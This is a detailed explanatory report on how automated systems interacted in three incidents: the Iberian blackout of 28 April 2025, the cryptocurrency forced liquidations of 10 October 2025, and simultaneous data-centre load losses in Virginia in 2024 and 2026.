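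The number of devices required is plausible. At 27,000 megawatts per hertz, a sudden change of about 2,000 megawatts is enough to exceed ENTSO-E's limit of 0.075 hertz. Around 184,000 car chargers of 11 kilowatts each could produce that change. Batteries would need only half the capacity, since a battery that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance by twice its rating. The devices would have to act almost simultaneously, because fast reserves are fully active within 30 seconds and a surge spread over several minutes would give slower reserves time to respond.

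Whether devices charge at the same time also depends on how they get the price. When battery owners bid in an auction, too much demand for charging at 2 a.m. raises the price for that period and moves some batteries to other slots. Chargers that read the price after the auction has closed do not affect it, so 100,000 of them with the same instruction will all charge in the same cheapest quarter-hour.

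Most published scenarios are still imagined or simulated. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical future smart grid, designed to identify risks, in which trading agents copy one another and make prices unstable. The 50Hertz study estimated how batteries might have behaved between June 2024 and July 2025 if their owners had followed auction prices. It left out continuous intraday trading, where programs can react to each other fastest, because this could not be simulated.

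The strongest field evidence therefore comes from ordinary power plants, which have moved Europe's grid frequency for years by following the same timetable. It supports the part of the scenario in which a market rule makes many machines act together, but not the part in which this alone causes a blackout. Price-related changes in output also came up in the investigation of the Iberian blackout of April 2025, but the immediate problem there was voltage.

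## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity after voltage rose too high. No earlier blackout in Europe had started this way. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The trade publication Digital Substation reports lost demand of 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

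ENTSO-E appointed 49 experts to investigate, and they published a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the members also included staff of Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, and of the CNMC, Spain's energy regulator. Both organisations' own decisions were in question. The panel stressed in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing for journalists, that it was not assigning liability and had found no single cause.

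### Two oscillations before the collapse

Wind and solar plants were generating about 70% of Spain's electricity. Many of them were in the southwest, so their power travelled a long way to customers in the north and east. The generators in a large grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs, and a disturbance can make power swing back and forth between weakly linked regions.

The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. and mostly affected Spain and Portugal, with one swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to inverters in one area of southern Spain. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes it to faulty controls at a single unnamed solar plant. The second oscillation, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, with one swing about every five seconds. Iberian generators swung in the opposite direction to those in eastern Europe, a pattern that grid engineers know well.

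Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the swings. They reduced Spain's exports to France, partly by cutting solar output in the south, and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the countries. Spanish operators also reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines that had been out of use, which strengthened the connections between the regions.

The oscillations died down, but these measures raised voltage by adding reactive power to the grid. A high-voltage line produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate, while the amount it consumes grows with the square of its current. If two parallel lines each produce 60 megavars, the unit of reactive power, and consume 100 when they carry 1,000 amperes, together they take 80 megavars from the grid, which holds voltage down. Connecting a third line reduces the current in each to 667 amperes and the consumption of each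 to 44 megavars, so the three lines together supply 47 megavars to the grid. Voltage rises, although customers are using as much electricity as before. Cutting exports also raises voltage, because it reduces the current in the lines.

Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. They reconnected some afterwards, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. After the second oscillation, Red Eléctrica asked for another power plant to help control voltage, but according to the energy publication Enlit's summary of the Spanish government's report, the plant could not start in time.

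By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts, within normal limits. The panel treats the oscillations as a condition for the blackout rather than its direct cause.

### Fixed power factor

A power plant can control voltage by absorbing more reactive power when voltage rises and less when it falls. Large conventional plants in Spain had to do this, but wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

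A plant's power factor is its real power divided by its apparent power, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its real and reactive power. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.203 megavars for each megawatt it produces, so a group of solar plants producing 2,000 megawatts absorbs 406 megavars. If the group cuts its output to 1,500 megawatts at the same power factor, it absorbs only 305. The other 101 megavars stay on the grid and raise the voltage, and the plants' settings don't make them absorb more to bring it back down.

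This is roughly what happened between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, when large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses the same power factor to estimate that the grid lost about 100 megavars of absorption. The actual figure depends on each plant's setting.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, lists schedule changes and market signals among the reasons plants reduce output. In Spain, changes in output could disturb voltage as well as frequency, because many renewable plants had no limit on how fast they could make them. The panel found that some of the changes affected voltage about as abruptly as switching a piece of grid equipment on or off.

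### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

The panel's timings show how quickly the disconnections followed one another:

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | 500 |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
| From 12:32:00 | Local networks draw more power from the main grid | 317 |
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 |
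| 12:33:16 | Solar plants disconnect in Badajoz | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France disconnects | – |

Part of the extra 317 megawatts on local networks arose because high voltage caused the inverters on rooftop solar panels to disconnect. Homes and businesses that had been using this solar power took electricity from the main grid instead. Higher voltage also makes some appliances use more electricity. The expert panel found that these changes reduced the load on some long-distance lines, presumably because more of the southwest's power was used nearby. The lighter loads pushed voltage up further, as in the three-line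 example.

Overvoltage protection then disconnected the transformer near Granada. The plants connected through it had been absorbing 165 megavars, while the earlier 500-megawatt reduction had removed an estimated 100 megavars of absorption. Losing these plants therefore probably raised voltage more than the earlier reduction did, even though it removed fewer megawatts of generation.

Modern Power Systems gives the voltage on the high-voltage side of the transformer at that moment as 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal range. The excessive voltage was on the other side, in the network that connected the plants to the transformer, so an operator watching only the main grid might see nothing wrong. A transformer can adjust the ratio between its two voltages by changing taps on its winding, but engineers build in a delay so that it does not react to every small fluctuation. If voltage on the main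 grid rises before the taps change, voltage on the plants' side rises too and can trigger their protection.

Something similar had happened earlier to railway transformers near Zaragoza. In its report, Red Eléctrica inferred that their owner had been too slow to change the taps, and called the episode a possible prelude to the later disconnections.

The two remaining groups of disconnections took place within about two seconds. Each removed more absorption, which raised voltage for the plants still connected. The groups grew from 355 to 727 and then 928 megawatts, as expected if the loop gain was above 1, but the ratios between them do not measure the gain because other changes were also raising voltage. According to EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, most overvoltage protection at Spanish wind and solar plants has a delay of only about a second, or less if the voltage is very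 high. The 19-second gap after the Granada disconnection therefore suggests that it brought other plants closer to their limits without immediately pushing them over.

The three groups came to 2,010 megawatts. Including the smaller plants and the extra demand from local networks, the total was about 2,500 megawatts. The large plants' earlier reductions raised it to about 3,000, close to what continental Europe's fast reserves could normally cover. But the disconnections were concentrated in one corner of the grid, and voltage was still rising.

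Until then, generators in Spain and Portugal had turned in step with those in the rest of Europe. The loss of so many plants weakened the forces that kept them in step, and from 12:33:19 the Iberian generators fell behind. The link to Morocco had already disconnected because of low frequency when protection relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to France. The direct-current link to France kept carrying a constant amount of power despite the emergency, until it disconnected three seconds later.

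The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia would not have prevented the Iberian grid from losing synchronism. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites this result against the claim by some commentators that a shortage of inertia caused the blackout.

### Load shedding and voltage

Falling frequency triggered automatic load shedding, which first disconnected pumps at hydroelectric plants and then other customers. Load shedding had helped in western Europe in 2006 and Great Britain in 2019, but in Iberia it probably worsened the voltage problem.

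Many customers have motors that consume reactive power, so disconnecting those customers leaves more of it on the grid. Suppose they use 1,000 megawatts of power and 200 megavars of reactive power. Disconnecting them reduces the power shortage by 1,000 megawatts, but it raises voltage about as much as if 1,000 megawatts of solar plants running at a power factor of 0.98 stopped absorbing reactive power. Power lines also carry less current and therefore consume less reactive power. Disconnecting customers thus dampens the feedback loop that runs through frequency but strengthens the one that runs through voltage.

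Bialek concludes that load shedding raised voltage in this way and caused more plants to disconnect. In its report, the Spanish government also thought load shedding might have contributed. The panel's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators. Albustami and Taha note the panel's finding that voltage was too high in many places before and during load shedding. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the voltage rise load shedding caused, and local network companies had few detailed recordings of those seconds.

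Load shedding could not have started the collapse, because it began only once the Iberian grid was already losing synchronism. The panel found that the automatic systems had worked as designed. Their designers had planned for a shortage of generation, and the panel called such plans "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

### Why nothing held the voltage down

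Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but several of the available reserves were too slow or did not respond as required. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade.

Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusted itself continuously could have limited the voltage rise. About 42% of reactor capacity stayed unused because operators had no time to choose and connect more reactors.

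Conventional plants could respond automatically, but there were few of them, particularly in the south, and voltage has to be controlled locally. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten such plants for the day. One became unavailable the afternoon before, and the company did not replace it in time, according to *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout*, a Balkan Green Energy News article on the government's findings. The number of these plants was the lowest that year.

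Some of the plants that were running did too little to control the voltage. Spanish rules required a conventional plant to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and the panel found that several large generators fell short. The government's investigators found that some had produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it. Even a plant that complied with the 75% rule could miss its target when it was most needed. The rule also did not specify how quickly a plant should respond to a change in voltage, and plants that broke it faced no penalty.

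Spain also allowed higher voltages than most of Europe. Its 400-kilovolt grid could occasionally operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the grid could be within its limits while some plants were close to disconnecting.

Many plants had protection settings that narrowed this margin further. Some disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and others disconnected immediately instead of waiting for a brief rise to pass. Grid operators learned how much these settings mattered only after the blackout, as had happened with the Australian wind turbines in 2016.

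### Missing records

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the larger disconnections, though it identified overvoltage protection in some cases. Plant owners often had no fault records from the seconds before the blackout, as pv magazine reports, and nobody routinely monitored solar installations smaller than 1 megawatt. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined data from their customers' rooftop panels, which showed that panels disconnected as voltage on the main grid rose.

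The overvoltage in Spain did not count as a breach of voltage limits on Europe's official scale for grid incidents. Voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only breaches longer than 30 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced on a legal blog in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

Despite these gaps, the evidence shows that automated systems interacted. Overvoltage protection disconnected the Granada transformer, which removed a measured amount of reactive power absorption, and voltage and further disconnections then rose together. A grid of this size should easily survive the loss of 355 megawatts. Albustami and Taha also reproduced the mechanism on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weaker evidence about Spain because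 the simulation did not model the Spanish grid. Because records are missing, it is unknown how many plants disconnected in response to high voltage and how many did so for other reasons.

### The dispute over responsibility

In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica blamed conventional plants for failing to provide the continuous voltage control that regulations required (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It argued that its own shunt reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for this failure, and that the plants it had scheduled would have been sufficient if they had complied. Aelec, which represents the large generating companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too little voltage control.

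The panel's findings partly support both sides. Several plants missed their targets, as Red Eléctrica claimed, but Red Eléctrica chose how many plants to schedule and did not replace the one that became unavailable. When Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, presented the government's findings, she blamed both Red Eléctrica's planning and the generators. She also called some of the disconnections "apparently improper", according to pv magazine.

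Solar companies had a different defence. Strategic Energy (2025) reported that the rules in force did not allow renewable plants to control voltage, though they were technically able to. Portugal's experience supports this argument, because the country required such plants to help control voltage automatically and, in Bialek's account, had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought its grid down.

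PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. Bialek agrees about the direct cause but adds that Spain had expanded renewable generation faster than it adapted its grid controls. These views are compatible, because Spain's solar plants let voltage rise but could have held it down with different settings.

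The CNMC found in March 2026 that existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout. On 17 April it opened 20 cases, including one against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" breach in how it planned the mix of plants for the day of the blackout. Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción de hasta 60 millones* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €60 million. The other 19 cases concerned suspected "serious" breaches at gas, renewable and nuclear plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy, Repsol and Bahía de Bizkaia Electricidad.

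These cases may never establish who caused the blackout. The regulator said that by opening them it was not attributing the blackout to the companies, and that some of the suspected breaches had lasted for long periods, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). A plant that broke a rule for months may have had no effect on the events of 28 April, and a plant may have contributed to the collapse even if it followed all the rules.

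The number of cases later grew to about fifty. In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. By early December, the regulator had calculated the first proposed fines but was still preparing to send them to the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). These fines were for minor breaches, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)).

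### Changes to voltage control

Red Eléctrica has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, the panel's most direct remedy for the feedback loop. A plant in this mode absorbs more reactive power when voltage rises, even if its output is falling. This counters the rise, whereas a plant with a fixed power factor and falling output would add to it. Because a plant can help only while it stays connected, the panel also asked grid companies to check the protection settings of existing plants, and recommended that new rules require small solar installations to withstand brief periods of high voltage.

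The panel recommended that Spain keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. If generators still had to stay connected up to at least 435 kilovolts, this would leave a 15-kilovolt margin above the grid's upper limit, where there had been little or none. The panel also recommended limits on how abruptly plants change output, and load shedding that avoids disconnecting local solar generation along with customers.

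Another recommendation was to switch shunt reactors automatically, because manual switching had been too slow. This would add more automated systems that respond to voltage, and they would need suitable delays. If many reactors connected at the same threshold, they could pull voltage down too far and then disconnect together. Bialek warns that engineers do not yet fully understand how inverters' control programs affect one another, and the first oscillation that day is an example of such a program malfunctioning.

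For future investigations, the panel proposed that grid companies and power producers practise supplying standard records within 24 hours of a major failure. All of its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

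## Forced liquidation in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges closed about $19 billion of their customers' positions within 24 hours, which de Vos (2025) of CoinDesk Data called the largest such event in the industry's history. Exchanges close losing positions to limit the damage, much as relays disconnect solar plants. But each closure could push the remaining positions closer to their own limits, as each disconnection could for the remaining plants in the Iberian blackout.

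### Leverage and automatic liquidation

Most trading in cryptocurrency derivatives is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. If a contract trades above the price of the coin, its buyers make regular payments to its sellers, which encourages traders to close the gap. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) puts trading in these contracts on centralised exchanges at about $58.5 trillion in 2024, more than three times the trading in the coins themselves.

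Their main attraction is leverage, the size of a position divided by the collateral behind it. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125. So that losing traders can pay, an exchange sets a maintenance margin, the smallest amount of a trader's own money that must remain in a position. If the amount falls below that, the exchange's software automatically sells the position.

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of Bitcoin futures, and the maintenance margin is 5% of the position's current value. If the price falls by 5.3%, the position is worth about $9,470 and the trader has about $470 left, just under 5%, so the exchange sells the position. In general, with leverage *L* and maintenance margin *m*, the exchange sells after a fall of (1/*L* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

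| Leverage | Exchange sells after a fall of | Collateral runs out after a fall of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 10% |

The gap between the last two columns is the exchange's room for error. If the exchange sells the $10,000 position at 8% below the starting price, the trader loses $800 and everyone gets paid. If it finds buyers only at 12% below, the loss is $1,200 and someone else must cover the missing $200.

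Like portfolio insurance in 1987, forced liquidation produces more selling as prices fall. Portfolio insurers could delay their sales, and many did, but a liquidation program sells at once. Traders who bought at similar prices with similar leverage also reach their limits together, so their simultaneous liquidations add to the feedback loop.

### How exchanges close winning positions

Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover debts like the missing $200. When a fund runs out, most exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions to cover the losing side's debts. According to *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026), the exchange BitMEX had to use auto-deleveraging in March 2017, after Bitcoin fell by roughly 30% in five minutes, and again in April 2019.

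Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller. Suppose a buyer bought at $100 with $10 of collateral, and the best remaining offer to buy is now $85. Selling at that price would lose $15, which is $5 more than the collateral. The exchange instead closes the buyer's position at $90, the price at which the collateral runs out, along with the position of a trader who had sold at $100. That trader makes $10 rather than the $15 available at the market price.

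Exchanges usually choose whose position to close by ranking winning traders in a queue by profit multiplied by leverage and starting at the top. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate that exchanges using such queues handle 95% of trading in perpetual futures. A queue can close one trader's position completely while leaving a nearly identical one untouched. A few exchanges instead take the same proportion of every winner's profit.

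Auto-deleveraging limits a fall in price by keeping the losing position out of the order book, where selling it would lower the price further. But it can also add to the fall by removing a market maker's hedge, a position whose gains offset losses elsewhere. Suppose a market maker owns $10 million of a coin and has sold $10 million of futures on it. A fall in price costs it nothing overall, because the futures gain what the coins lose. If the exchange closes the futures after a 10% fall, the market maker has $9 million of unhedged coins. It can sell them into the falling market, look for a new hedge when few traders are buying, or accept the risk and stop quoting prices. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that losing a hedge this way may also lead to the liquidation of the rest of a portfolio.

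Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in traditional futures markets, also share out losses that a failed member cannot pay, but people usually manage the process and courts can settle disputes afterwards. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains why crypto exchanges automate the process. Crypto markets never close, many customers are anonymous, and anyone who expects to share a loss can withdraw money within minutes. A delay could therefore start a run on the exchange.

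### The half-hour after the tariff announcement

Traders had borrowed heavily before the crash. The crypto finance company Galaxy reports that open interest in crypto futures, the value of all outstanding contracts, grew by 41% in the third quarter of 2025 and reached a record $220 billion on 6 October. Bitcoin had just reached a record price of more than $126,000.

The trigger was President Trump's response to Chinese limits on exports of rare earths. The times below, in UTC, come from *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* (2025) for the tariffs, Chitra and colleagues for Hyperliquid, and the exchange Binance for its own systems:

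| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | Trump threatens new tariffs on Chinese imports |
| 20:50 | Trump confirms a tariff of 100% from 1 November |
| 21:16 to 21:27 | Hyperliquid repeatedly closes winning positions |
| 21:18 to 21:51 | Transfers between customers' accounts slow down at Binance |
| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their lowest point |
| 21:36 to 22:15 | Binance's reference prices for three collateral tokens deviate sharply |

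Bitcoin fell as low as $104,783, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Smaller coins lost much more of their value. CoinDesk's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* calculates an average fall of about 47% across the tokens it tracks, compared with roughly 41% in the May 2021 crash.

Some coins briefly traded at almost nothing on Binance. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) explains that sellers had used up the recent buy orders and reached forgotten ones, some dating from 2019. These old orders had the same effect as the one-cent stub quotes in the flash crash of 2010. A few other prices appeared as zero on customers' screens, but only because of a display error.

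As prices fell, market makers' programs reduced their exposure, as they had in 2010. Binance cited figures from the data company Kaiko showing that offers to buy nearly vanished on several major exchanges at the worst point.

Hyperliquid offers the best view of what happened next because it publishes its trades. In 12 minutes it closed about $2.1 billion of positions in about 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging, a procedure that exchanges had designed as a last resort to use once. Chitra counts 34,983 individual closures, affecting 19,337 accounts.

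Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short, and that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more of the winners' profits than it needed. Hyperliquid had to decide how much to close before knowing what price the losing positions would fetch. Chitra and colleagues found that another method would have reduced the excess to about $3 million, though they chose and tested it with hindsight. The estimates also depend on how a winner's loss is defined. Chitra, who works at the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, changed that definition after critics objected to an earlier version of the paper.

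### Collateral priced on a failing market

Many exchanges let customers pool their coins as collateral for all their positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that pooling saves money in calm markets but exposes a whole portfolio to its weakest asset under stress. At Binance, the weak assets were USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, tokens representing ether and Solana coins that earn rewards.

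Binance calculated the value of these tokens largely from trades on its own exchange. Suppose the trader in the earlier example had used 1,000 USDe as collateral instead of $1,000. After a 3% fall in Bitcoin, the trader has lost $300, but the position is safe if a USDe is worth a dollar. If the price of USDe on Binance drops below about 78 cents, the exchange liquidates the position, even if USDe still trades near a dollar everywhere else. Selling the trader's collateral can then lower its price on Binance further and bring other customers to their liquidation thresholds.

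Arbitrageurs would normally buy the cheap tokens on Binance and sell them elsewhere, but high fees and congestion on the Ethereum network made this difficult by slowing transfers between exchanges. Haseeb Qureshi, of the investment firm Dragonfly, said that deposits and withdrawals at Binance were also blocked and that market makers' trading connections were failing, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* Binance says those connections worked normally, but acknowledges that transfers between customers' accounts slowed down, which stopped some people from adding collateral in time. Traffic had risen to 5 to 10 times its normal level and exposed a database fault, according to an account of Binance's review on the website of a rival exchange, MEXC.

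### The missing liquidation figures

The $19 billion figure is the total size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the amount traders lost. At ten times leverage, for example, the collateral behind those positions would be $1.9 billion.

The total is also uncertain. Galaxy puts it at a little over $17 billion, including $10.08 billion on Hyperliquid, $4.58 billion on Bybit and $2.31 billion on Binance. Binance is the largest exchange, so its low figure suggests either that its customers fared much better or that the public count missed many of its liquidations. The Australian exchange Independent Reserve said soon after the crash that the $19 billion figure might be an underestimate. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance no longer provides its files of individual liquidations for any date, so the paper infers the timing of forced sales from changes in open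 interest and trading.

According to Galaxy, open interest fell by about $62 billion between 9 and 10 October, but this doesn't measure total forced liquidations either. The fall includes positions that traders closed by choice, as well as the drop in value of contracts that stayed open as prices fell.

### News, leverage or exchange design

In a review published in January 2026, Binance blamed the liquidations on the tariff news, heavy leverage and a lack of buyers. CoinDesk's summary, *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026), notes that US shares also had their largest one-day fall in six months. Binance says that about 75% of the day's liquidations happened before the prices of the three collateral tokens went wrong.

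Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, blamed "irresponsible marketing campaigns by certain companies" for the crash, as DL News' *Binance campaign triggered October crypto collapse, says OKX CEO* reports. Binance had promoted USDe with a yield of 12%. Xu argued that customers treated USDe like cash and built up leverage by borrowing against it to buy more. If a lender advances 80 cents for each dollar of collateral, a customer can repeat this until $100 of savings supports almost $500 of USDe. A fall of about 20% in USDe's price then wipes out the savings. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, called the accusations against the exchange "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

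The timing counts against Xu's claim that USDe caused the crash. Binance has an obvious interest in the times it reports, but Hyperliquid's public records support them. Hyperliquid had finished closing winning positions by 21:27, nine minutes before the severe fall in USDe on Binance. Smaller deviations in USDe's price may have begun earlier, but the severe fall came too late to cause the market's low point.

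Binance's other fault is more likely to have deepened the fall, because transfers slowed at 21:18, two or three minutes before prices reached their lowest. Customers who could not move collateral may have added to the last part of the decline. The collateral prices could also have caused serious losses on Binance afterwards. The Defiant reports rough estimates that sales of $60 million to $90 million of USDe caused $500 million to $1 billion of liquidations on the exchange. If the remaining 25% of liquidations means 25% of Binance's own total, it comes to about $580 million on Galaxy's count, near the bottom of that range. If that count is too low, the losses could have been larger.

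Binance also argued that forced sales made up a small part of its trading volume. This is weak evidence, because volume includes coins that traders resell within seconds, as they did with futures contracts in May 2010.

The tariff news explains why prices fell, but it does little to explain why the average token fell 47% or why a dollar token traded at very different prices on different exchanges. Leverage fits the evidence better as the main amplifier, since liquidations and auto-deleveraging also hit exchanges that did not share Binance's faults. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, and their relative importance remains disputed.

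The automated programs are known to have interacted. Liquidation programs sold because prices were falling, market makers' programs withdrew, and there were then fewer buyers for the next liquidations. Hyperliquid's records show that losses exceeded collateral in successive rounds. Even Binance, which had reason to blame the news alone, says that small liquidations moved prices sharply once buyers had gone.

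### Trading after the crash

Open interest, the number of positions traders held, is better documented for the following months than market depth, the quantity they were offering to buy and sell. Galaxy found that futures open interest fell by 39% over the last quarter of 2025. According to Chitra, Hyperliquid's open interest was still down by nearly half at the end of November, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive auto-deleveraging for the difference.

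In early 2026, Adam McCarthy of Kaiko said traders had probably stepped back to reassess their risks. Bitcoin fell more than 6% on one Saturday around that time, and analysts at the exchange Bitfinex said thin liquidity had made the weekend's falls worse. This suggests markets were still fragile almost four months after the crash, but trading is often thin at weekends, and prices had fallen a long way for other reasons.

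Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose collateral had lost its value on the exchange, and later put its total compensation at more than $328 million. According to Bloomberg, Binance offered customers and businesses about $600 million in total.

Binance also changed how it values WBETH and BNSOL, using the amount of ether or Solana coins that each token represents instead of the token's latest price on the exchange. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* reports that Binance had announced this change only days before the crash. The new method prevents liquidations caused by a brief local fall in a token's price. However, if Binance has to sell the tokens during such a fall, it may receive less than their collateral value.

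The news site AMBCrypto reports that Binance says it has also added reference prices from other exchanges, improved its circuit breakers and expanded its stress tests. If one exchange paused trading, traders could still sell elsewhere, as they did when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in pound futures in 2016.

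## Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia, 2024 and 2026

Large customers can disturb a grid by leaving it, just as generators can. Northern Virginia has the largest collection of data centres in the world. On 10 July 2024, 17 February 2025 and 22 July 2026, many of them switched to their own power supplies at almost the same moment. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts on each of the first two dates and by about 3,800 megawatts on the third.

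### How a data centre switches to backup power

A data centre's computers and cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage dips, so its owner installs an uninterruptible power supply between them and the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes the common designs. A controller measures the incoming voltage and switches the computers to batteries as soon as it dips. If the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds, the controller switches them back to the grid. If it doesn't, the batteries power the computers until a diesel generator starts.

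After a single dip, the data centre's demand disappears and soon returns, but some data centres stay off the grid much longer. In one design, a heavy flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff normally have to reconnect the data centre by hand, even after a dip of a twentieth of a second.

Other data centres count voltage dips, and the counter can work with either large central batteries or small ones in each rack of computers. Typically, the third dip within a minute switches the data centre to backup power, where it stays until a person reconnects it to the grid. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. Wind turbines in South Australia had a similar limit in 2016.

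### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Protection relays disconnected the line, and equipment at each end then automatically reconnected it. This often works because many short circuits, such as those caused by lightning, end once the current stops. This one was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and reduced the nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal until the relays disconnected the line again.

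The two ends made their first attempt together, half a second after the original fault, and their second and third attempts separately. The fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reconnection attempts and the counters. The episode meets the three conditions for an established interaction, because the counters responded to dips that other automated equipment produced, and a single dip would have caused a much shorter loss. It was also a common response, because many data centres used similar settings.

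A change on either side could have prevented most of the loss. The original fault and the first attempt produced two dips, and each later round produced two more. If the rounds had been more than a minute apart, a counter set to three dips in a minute would never have reached its limit. Spacing them that far apart might, however, keep a line with a temporary fault out of service longer. A counter set to three dips in 15 seconds would not have reached its limit either, but the margin would have been only one second.

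### Why frequency and voltage rose

When demand disappears, the surplus power speeds up generators' rotors and raises the grid's frequency. In 2024 the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle back to 60.

When demand drops suddenly, voltage rises because power lines carry less current and consume less reactive power, as in the Iberian blackout. Capacitor banks, which supply reactive power to hold voltage up when demand is heavy, add to the rise because they stay connected. Their output grows with the square of the voltage, so at 7% above normal, the peak in 2024, they supply about 14% more. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting some of them.

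Neither rise was dangerous. NERC was more concerned that engineers had planned the grid for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of customers on this scale, and that operators had not expected such a loss. It advised grid companies to study how much demand a fault could remove, and to allow for these losses when setting automatic reconnection. Cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites had caused similar incidents on other North American grids.

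### The loose connection of 22 July 2026

Just before 8 a.m. on 22 July 2026, one of a pair of wires pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it to a structure on another 230-kilovolt line. Dominion Energy, the local electricity company, thought badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat, and planned to finish a formal analysis of the cause in September. Its preliminary findings appear with PJM's in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation from 6 August.

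The relays again worked correctly, and the automatic attempts to reconnect the line followed almost the same timetable as in 2024:

| Event | Seconds after first fault, 2024 | Seconds after first fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, both ends | 0.5 | About 1 |
| Second attempt, one end | 16 | 16 |
| Second attempt, other end | 21 | 21 |
| Main loss of demand | 16 (1,260 MW) | 24 (2,970 MW) |
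| Third attempt, one end | 76 | 76 |
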